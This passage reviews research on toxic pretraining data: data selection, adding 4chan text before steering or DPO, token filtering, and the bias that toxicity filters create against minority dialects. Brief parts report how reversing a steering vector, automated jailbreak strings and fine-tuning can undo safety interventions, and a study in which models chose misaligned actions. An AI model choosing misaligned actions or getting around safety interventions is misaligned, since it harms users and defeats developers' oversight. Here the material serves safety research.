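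Longpre and colleagues also trained models on *The Pile*, leaving out one source at a time. Toxic generation fell by 6.2% without books and rose by 4.2% without Wikipedia. Both changes are in the expected direction, but Wikipedia made up only about 2% of the text, and removing it raised toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 4 points. Such a large effect from so little text is hard to believe, which suggests that differences of a few points between single runs may be due to chance.

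A target of Wikipedia alone would presumably be cleaner, but no experiment here shows how it would affect a model's toxicity, because the supposed Wikipedia-only model, CTRL-WIKI, was also trained on much other data. Such a target would also exclude books, and removing those lowered question-answering performance by 2.8%, compared with 0.4% for removing Wikipedia.

### DSIR on web text that is already curated

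Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, tested DSIR with its usual target. They first removed duplicates and low-quality documents from two Common Crawl snapshots, and they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 165 billion tokens. DSIR raised average accuracy on six language tests from 54.30 to 54.48 (54.44 in their results table). Applying it to each source separately raised accuracy to 54.71.

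These gains are small compared with the variation between settings. Accuracy was 54.55 when DSIR kept 80% of the documents, 54.25 at 87.5% and 54.71 at 95%, with no clear pattern. At 95%, the selected text is also nearly the same as the pool, so training on it should change the model little. The choice of target mattered more. Adding scientific papers to Wikipedia and books lowered accuracy to 54.02, and using only scientific text as the target lowered it to 53.71, below the result without DSIR.

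Parmar and colleagues tried DSIR with a target set of documents that their own classifiers had rated low in toxicity and high in quality. Accuracy was 54.90 without DSIR, 55.35 with Wikipedia and books as the target, and 55.63 with the clean, high-quality target. They conclude that DSIR allows selection for low toxicity without a loss of accuracy. The results support the claim about accuracy, but none of their English tests measures toxicity, so whether the model became less toxic is unknown. On GPT-2, a clean target lowered toxicity less than random selection did.

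Other results from Parmar and colleagues help explain why crude toxicity filters reduce accuracy. They classified documents from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots by subject, quality and toxicity. The sensitive-subjects category had the third-highest share of high-quality documents, and the toxicity classifier also flagged it heavily. Most of these documents were news articles about subjects such as war and protest. When they used toxicity ratings to decide how often to sample each group of documents, accuracy fell from 56.81 to 54.99 or 53.62, depending on how they formed the groups. Using quality ratings instead raised accuracy to as much as 57.88.

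### When more compute makes filters unnecessary

Quality filters may stop helping once models are large enough and train for long enough. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on a pool of 670 million tokens, repeating the text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered pool eventually gave the best predictions of held-out text.

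The compute needed for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data rises steeply with the size of the pool. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, about the size of Common Crawl in 2023, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered data would beat using RefinedWeb, a widely used filtering recipe, at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. A weaker form of the trend is already visible in practice, with larger models doing better on less strictly filtered data. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which Reflection published with its first open-weight model, divides English web text into twenty quality tiers. The smallest test models did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six, and Reflection kept nine for the final model.

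Mohri and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores but not toxicity, and their filters select text by language, repetition and general quality. Their result still weakens one argument for removing toxic text, that junk interferes with learning. A large model trained for long enough can apparently train on bad text and still learn good text well.

A model can learn bad text without reproducing it. Mohri and colleagues propose that a large model handles good and bad data in separate components, which means it has learned both. A toxic prompt could then activate the toxic component more accurately than before.

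One of their experiments with deliberately damaged text supports the same conclusion. They added documents with shuffled words, twice as many as there were documents in the original pool, and a model with 330 million parameters became better at predicting normal text. The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, where the model has no context for identifying the kind of text. By analogy, a model trained on the raw web and given no prompt should start toxic documents about as often as they occur on the web, regardless of training compute. Better prediction of web text includes better prediction of abusive text, so a developer who wants less toxic output still has to change the data or the later training.

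### Keeping unsafe text in another form

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote much of the harmful text instead of deleting it. Two classifiers rated web documents from 0 to 5 for harm, and each document received the higher rating so that few unsafe documents were missed. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote harmful passages to include an explanation of what was wrong with them. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. It also turned the worst documents into short moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

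Documents that remained harmful received a special marker at random points. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam drops candidate continuations that the model predicts are likely to be followed by that marker. The full approach lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. This rate measures compliance with harmful requests, not toxicity, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

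In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of these measures. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before then, the models saw only text rated safe. A fourth model saw only that text throughout, which is equivalent to using a perfect filter that doesn't replace what it removes.

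With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four before any instruction tuning. The models first given the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. This may be because a model that has seen little harmful material does not recognise a harmful request as something to refuse, as Longpre and colleagues' finding on detection suggests.

The differences between the models were clearest after Sam and colleagues fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems. With ordinary sampling, the models stayed safest when the safety data was introduced at the start or after 20% of training. With SafeBeam, introducing it at the start worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means.

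An earlier start also means more safety data, so timing and amount vary together. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most safety data were not always the safest, which reasonably suggests that amount alone does not explain the results. Average accuracy on general tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% and was highest with the earliest start, so the safety data did not appear to reduce general performance. Like Maini and colleagues, they tested whether models complied with harmful requests, so whether the same timing would be best for reducing toxicity is still unknown.

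### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards a whole page because of a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead. They filtered out medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field.

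The method also made the model easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, the model pretrained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. This seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues, whose filtered models were worse at recognising what the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford think toxicity is a different kind of problem. A model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar terms, but toxic sentences consist largely of words the model has also seen in harmless contexts. Token filtering might keep the useful parts of a page that contains a slur, but its success with medicine is weak evidence that it would work on contempt expressed in everyday words.

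### Quality and safety as separate jobs in a 2026 model

Reflection treated quality and safety as separate problems when it filtered data for its 501-billion-parameter model, which trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates and low-quality documents cut the English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. One test of the quality classifier used difficult cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. Reflection removed sexually explicit and similar content in a separate step.

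Most of the safety work came after pretraining. Reflection trained a second copy of the model on examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful, then merged that copy's abilities into the final model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Neither rate measures toxic language, so they don't show how the pretraining filter affected the model's toxicity.

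## Adding toxic forum text to pretraining on purpose

Developers filter out toxic text because they assume that a model trained on less of it will be less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this assumption can fail when developers detoxify the model after pretraining. They added text from 4chan to clean web text. Models trained on this mix were more toxic at first, but after the same detoxifying steps they were usually less toxic than models trained on clean text alone. This is the strongest challenge to removing toxic text, because adding it is also meant to make models less toxic.

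### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters from scratch, using the open Olmo-1B design. Every model received the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and 4chan text was added to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the training data. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds. Adding toxic text therefore didn't reduce the amount of clean text, but it gave some models up to 28% more text in total.

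The added text had little effect on general ability. With equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data and 31.4% at 25% (guessing would score 25%). The models also became better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose, which agrees with what Longpre and colleagues found when they filtered out toxic text.

Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, which overstates how much toxic text it adds. The exchanges that Jiang and colleagues sampled from the same 4chan dataset for rewriting had an average Perspective score of 0.19, so at most 38% of them can have scored 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for toxicity. A corpus with 10% 4chan text therefore probably contains less than 5% toxic text by that threshold.

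### Why more toxic text might help

The argument starts from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless concept, pushing the activations 10 units along the toxicity direction also moves them 8 units along the harmless one. With an overlap of 0.2, they move only 2 units along it, so a developer could suppress toxicity with less damage.

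Li and colleagues expected rare concepts to be more entangled, and tested this on a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 artificial features. With so many features, the largest overlap can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

In practice, entanglement was around 0.8 for the common features. It was higher for features that were rare in the training data, and fell towards 0.8 as they became more frequent.

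They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a text is toxic, rather than measuring entanglement in the language models. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, using 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human toxicity ratings. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate.

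The probe results support the theory only modestly, because a direction can identify toxic text well and still overlap with harmless concepts. The probe comparison also used the 0% and 25% models, whereas steering worked best at 10%, so it is unclear whether models that yield better probes are also easier to steer.

Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic entries for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. But the clean model's list includes "Gay" and the 4chan model's includes "Jews", neither of which is toxic in itself. The directions may partly represent which groups a text mentions. If so, steering could make a model avoid mentioning those groups instead of discussing them politely.

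### Steering the models

Inference-time intervention, or steering, changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. Li and colleagues picked the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. At each word, they shifted the output $h$ of each of these heads by a fixed amount. In simplified form,

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ points away from toxicity and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). PPLM, by contrast, works out a new adjustment at every step.

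The next table gives Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. These scores are a different measure from the toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations reported for GPT-2. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on OpenWebText, so lower is better.

| Training text and later intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
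| Clean, prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompting | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

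Prompting means putting an instruction to be respectful and unbiased before the text. On RealToxicityPrompts, it had no effect on the clean model's toxicity score, but it lowered the 4chan model's score by 21 points, to below the clean model's.

Comparing the models at equal loss is slightly fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength, because the same shift can disturb one model more than another. At a loss of 2.65, a straight line between the clean model's weak and medium steering results gives toxicity scores of about 34 on ToxiGen and 24 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 4chan model scored 16 and 20. At a loss of 2.85, the clean model would score about 21 and 14.7, against 8.2 and 14.3 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's advantage remains large on ToxiGen but nearly disappears on RealToxicityPrompts. The larger gain may not carry over to other kinds of toxicity, because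 ToxiGen's statements concern ethnic and sexual minorities, who are favourite targets on 4chan, and the probes also used ToxiGen.

In the results Li and colleagues report, strong steering of the clean model gave a lower toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts than weak steering of the 4chan model, and weak steering of the clean model gave a lower loss. These results contradict their claim that weak steering of the 4chan model beat all the baselines at the lowest loss. Strong steering of the 4chan model produced the lowest toxicity of all, but it raised perplexity from about 14 to 25.

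They also tried two methods that label the pretraining text by toxicity and then prompt the model with a non-toxic label. The method that did better on ToxiGen scored 18.99 there, close to the score of the 4chan model with weak steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same method scored 30.09, hardly better than the clean model without intervention.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Steering is still an unusual way to align a model, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning on instruction-answer pairs and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

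| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Adding 4chan text improved fine-tuning by only about 2 points but helped DPO much more. With 10% 4chan text, DPO reached 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts with a loss of 2.73, a better combination than any steered model achieved. This is the paper's most important result for developers and the hardest to explain. DPO lowered the clean model's score by 1.5 points and the 4chan model's by 33 points. A one-point improvement in probe accuracy seems too small to explain that difference, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a training run on it.

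Another explanation is that the model learns to associate hostility with 4chan text as a distinct source, which fits the separate components for good and bad text that Mohri and colleagues propose. If the model tied toxic writing to a recognisable forum style, a polite instruction or preference training could move it away from the whole style at once. This would also explain the success of prompting, which doesn't depend on probes.

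Adding more 4chan text to the pretraining data stopped reducing toxicity at a share of around 10% with steering and between 10 and 15% with DPO. Beyond that, toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model with the same intervention. Li and colleagues call a 25% share exaggerated and advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They don't know why toxicity rises again.

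### When the intervention is missing or reversed

The benefit depends entirely on steering the model afterwards. Without steering, the 10% model scored 8 points worse on ToxiGen and 15 points worse on RealToxicityPrompts than the clean model. A company that serves the model from its own computers can keep steering on, but anyone who can download the weights can leave it out, or reverse the sign of $v$ to push the model towards toxicity. If 4chan text makes the toxicity direction cleaner, it should make it easier to steer the model towards toxicity as well as away from it. Li and colleagues did not test this risk.

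One test used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. That gap is only 15 requests, which could be chance, and strong steering had damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's.

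Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a safety intervention, even when nobody intends it to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own activations on dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon made it ineffective, while models pretrained without the dangerous biological text still lacked that knowledge. Maini and colleagues found that fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled compliance with harmful requests in a conventionally pretrained model that had received safety training. Neither team tested the steering used on the 4chan models, but a developer who relies on an intervention applied after pretraining should check it again after every round of fine-tuning.

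### Larger models and later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a larger model. In theory, the benefit might be smaller, because a model with more dimensions has more room to keep concepts apart. In the toy model's formula, going from four to eight dimensions halves the minimum overlap to 0.21. But a larger model may also represent more concepts, which would use up some of that room.

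Large training sets also contain a lot of toxic text. If 0.6% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were toxic, the share of toxic documents in C4, it would contain 90 billion toxic tokens. The 10% model was trained on about 2 billion tokens from 4chan. If the absolute amount matters more than the share, current models may not need any toxic text added to their training data.

The closest larger experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by Geodesic Research, studied misalignment instead of toxicity. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, the model given extra text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the ordinary mix, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues. But the model given extra text about well-behaved AI did better still. When both had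 a prompt asking for good behaviour, it chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary mix. Some of the models that received the negative text only late in training stayed more misaligned after post-training, so adding bad text may not be safe at every stage.

*Deep Ignorance*, the main published reply, by O'Brien and colleagues, suggests limiting the claim to general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model may need to know about in order to avoid. Precise knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, comes from a small part of the training data, and removing that part works. This distinction would also explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text made refusal training on medicine more effective.

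A model can learn about toxic behaviour without reading raw forum posts. Maini and colleagues found that pretraining only on the safest web text raised harmful compliance, measured after fine-tuning on mathematics, from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful text lowered it to 33.6%, and also adding refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Sam and colleagues found that introducing such material earlier, especially with harmfulness markers, made it easier to separate safe from harmful text with a probe. However, the model with the clearest separation was the safest only with SafeBeam, so a clear internal representation of harm is evidently not enough without a method that uses it.

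Other work still supports suppressing or removing toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that finds the tokens in the training data that contribute most to toxicity and suppresses their effect during training. It made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training, and up to three times less toxic than alternatives such as DPO. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small training corpus were toxic, and removing them significantly reduced the model's social bias. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce it as much. Neither result refutes Li and colleagues, who also found that models trained on clean text are less toxic before any intervention.

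### DAPT or DSIR before other alignment training

Gehman and colleagues measured toxicity immediately after DAPT, and Kang and colleagues measured it immediately after training on text selected by DSIR. Toxicity rankings made at that stage can reverse after alignment training. In the 4chan experiment, the clean model scored 8 points better than the 10% model on ToxiGen before any intervention, but 11 points worse after DPO. A developer who plans further alignment training should therefore choose the data by the toxicity of the finished model.

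The concern is greater for DSIR than for DAPT if a developer uses DSIR with a clean target to choose the whole pretraining corpus. The model would resemble the clean C4 model, which was less toxic at first but possibly harder to improve. A short DAPT run on clean documents probably leaves much of what the model learned from toxic text in place, since even the more direct training that Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested left traces of it.

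Li and colleagues did not test using either method before steering or DPO. A useful experiment would give the same DPO training to copies of one model, some with DAPT first and some without, and measure their toxicity again after ordinary fine-tuning. If a model will be released without further alignment, their results don't support adding toxic text, and DAPT on clean text remains the better choice.

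## Filtered models judged by people and tested on minority dialects

Nearly all the toxicity results so far come from automatic scorers. Crowd workers' ratings of text from DAPT and SGEAT models showed a smaller drop in toxicity than Perspective's scores did. Welbl and colleagues had people rate models trained on filtered web text, and also checked whether filtering had made the models worse at predicting text by and about minority groups.

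### C4 without its higher-scoring documents

They retrained their 1.4-billion-parameter C4 model from scratch after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cut-offs are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 they consider advisable for moderating comments. Few C4 documents reach the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5, so nearly everything the filters removed was harmless by that standard.

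They also tested an output filter like the one Wang and colleagues combined with SGEAT, but used a separate toxicity classifier instead of Perspective. The table gives toxicity probabilities.

| Model | C4 documents kept | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Cut-off 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
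| Cut-off 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Unfiltered, output filter | 100% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Cut-off 0.2, output filter | 85% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Cut-off 0.05, output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The mildest training filter removed only 15% of the documents and still reduced toxicity on toxic prompts about half as much as the strictest filter did. Filtering the output of the model trained on unfiltered data worked better than any training filter alone.

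Part of the remaining toxicity came from the usual test, which made the strictest filter look less effective than it was. The test stops at 20 tokens, which can cut a word short and leave a rude one, such as "ass". When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for the unfiltered model and from 0.17 to 0.04 for the model with the strictest filter. Cut-off words may not explain the whole change, because longer passages also give the scorer more context.

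### Human ratings and false alarms

At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per model. Average human toxicity ratings fell roughly as average Perspective scores did, so the detoxified models were less toxic by human judgment too. The annotators often disagreed about individual texts, for instance when a passage reported on a war or quoted an insult to object to it. In a survey of the annotators during the project, 62% said the work harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

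Perspective's scores for individual texts matched human ratings less closely as the models became less toxic. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 with the strictest training filter and 0.17 with the output filter added. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were harmless. They included a description of a beer (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95).

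This can happen even if the scorer doesn't change. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and each model writes 10,000 texts.

| Model | Toxic texts | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | False alarms among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 500 | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| After detoxification | 25 | 20 | 100 | 83% |

Almost all the truly toxic text is gone, but the number of false alarms hardly changes, so lowering the score further would mostly mean removing harmless text.

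Some of the text that Perspective scores as toxic mentions minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring outputs. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the outputs containing the word and judged 32% to be false alarms and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear. A developer who kept optimising against Perspective could lower the score further just by making the model avoid mentioning gay people.

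### What the filtered models predicted worse

The strictest filter raised the model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.17 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1, which is a 19% rise in perplexity. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, perplexity rose about 2.5 times. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the wider context of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model with less than a third of the parameters scored 41.9%. Despite these declines in performance, annotators rated the filtered model's writing almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before.

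Filtering raised the loss more on text about some groups than others. Welbl and colleagues measured this with Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most for Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted text about them better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), so filtering evidently introduced a bias here instead of enlarging an old one.

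They also compared tweets in African American English (AAE) with tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with White Americans. AAE has its own grammatical rules, and a speaker may leave out "is", as in "he at home". The unfiltered model already predicted the AAE tweets worse (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

When the tweets served as prompts, Perspective's scores and the annotators' ratings differed on which dialect led to more toxic output. Human scores are the average share of raters who called a continuation toxic.

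| Measure | Unfiltered, AAE | Unfiltered, White-aligned | Cut-off 0.05, AAE | Cut-off 0.05, White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human score | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering. They could have missed a small difference, since each cell had 100 continuations and standard errors were as high as 0.04, but much of the gap in Perspective's scores probably comes from how Perspective scores the dialects.

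Loss can also miss a bias completely. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every document with a probability of at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens rises by at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If a filter accepted text about women only once in a million attempts, the per-token loss on a 500-token document about women would rise by at most 0.028, even though the model would almost never produce such a document. So although a large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, a small gap is only weak evidence of fairness.

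### DAPT on paired tweets

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 medium: DAPT, PPLM, GeDi (which uses a smaller model to steer each word choice) and an output filter. For DAPT, it used online comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic, whereas Gehman and colleagues used the web pages with the lowest toxicity scores.

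The test set paired tweets in African American English (AAE) with White-aligned equivalents, so differences in subject are unlikely to explain the results. Another 1,000 tweets contained identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all the harmless tweets, but more for those in AAE or with identity words. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with identity words.

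Stronger detoxification made the imbalance worse. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned tweets, and the ratio approached 400 with GeDi at an extreme strength. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues reduced GeDi's strength to a hundredth of its default because the default produced almost infinite perplexities.

Crowd workers compared the four methods' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, and the workers rated all but DAPT as less fluent. On AAE prompts, however, every method's continuations went off topic more often. For example, one prompt describes confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. The DAPT model continued the White-aligned version sensibly but continued the AAE version with a remark about wearing a dress in one's sixties.

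Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for rudeness. Much online abuse also targets minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. In DAPT, the same labels leave too little of this language in the "non-toxic" set, so the model learns to assign it low probability.

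This explanation is plausible, but the experiment lacks a baseline that applies DAPT to randomly chosen comments, which would show how much of the extra damage to AAE comes from the labels. Further training on any narrow set of comments might hurt AAE most, because GPT-2 was already weakest on it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that moving from comments to tweets accounts for part of the general rise in perplexity.

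### How a biased scorer removes harmless text

In Welbl and colleagues' sample, 27.9% of AAE tweets and 15.4% of White-aligned tweets scored above 0.5 on Perspective. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AAE curve would sit about 0.4 standard deviations higher. Suppose that a pool has 90,000 White-aligned and 10,000 AAE documents, all harmless, with that gap in their scores. A cut-off $c$ standard deviations from the White-aligned average then keeps

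$$\Phi(c)\ \text{of the White-aligned documents and}\ \ \Phi(c-0.4)\ \text{of the AAE documents}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The percentages in the first column below refer to the White-aligned documents.

| Selection rule | White-aligned kept | AAE kept | AAE share of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% |
| Remove the highest-scoring 2% | 88,200 | 9,509 | 9.7% |
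| Keep the lowest-scoring half | 45,000 | 3,446 | 7.1% |
| Keep the lowest-scoring 2% | 1,800 | 71 | 3.8% |

The scorer is equally biased in every row. Removing the most toxic-scoring documents barely changes the AAE share, but lowest-toxicity selection cuts it by more than half. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, and the gap on web pages may differ from the gap on tweets. Still, a strict cut-off at the low-toxicity end will generally magnify a small bias in the scores.

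### Audits of filters on web text

C4's own word list had a similar effect. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the list reduced the number of documents classified as AAE by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the corpus as a whole lost about 8%. The paper also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality on web text, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than White-aligned English.

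OpenWebText, the source of the original DAPT documents, had only 2,684 AAE documents out of 8 million. An unbiased 2% sample would have included about 54 AAE documents among some 150,000. DAPT on such text therefore exposes a model to almost no AAE, regardless of how the documents are scored.

These counts are rough because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes. Native speakers found AAE features in only 23% of the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Keeping more text that resembles AAE would not by itself give a model a good sample of how people speak the dialect.

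Filters can also change how often a corpus mentions certain people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents and 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western ones.

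| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
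| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women more often than men. That holds clearly for three of the five filters, but Perspective, which removed very little at a cut-off of 0.8, removed women and men at practically equal rates. Some of the difference was also intended, since the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

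The two quality filters removed sentences mentioning men more often, but they were poor at removing toxicity. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged (93.5% according to the paper's text). The OpenWebText filter kept 55% and 69.3%, respectively. Both therefore slightly raised the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

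*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that block harmful prompts or answers. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The guardrail Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively. Dolma's classifier flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often (20.5%) than those mentioning cisgender people (23.0%).

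The gaps are large, but the absolute rates are hard to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues say they were measured on sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which would make them much higher than on ordinary text. But if every sentence had been flagged at least once, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. The audit is better evidence that the filters treat groups differently than of how much text each group loses.

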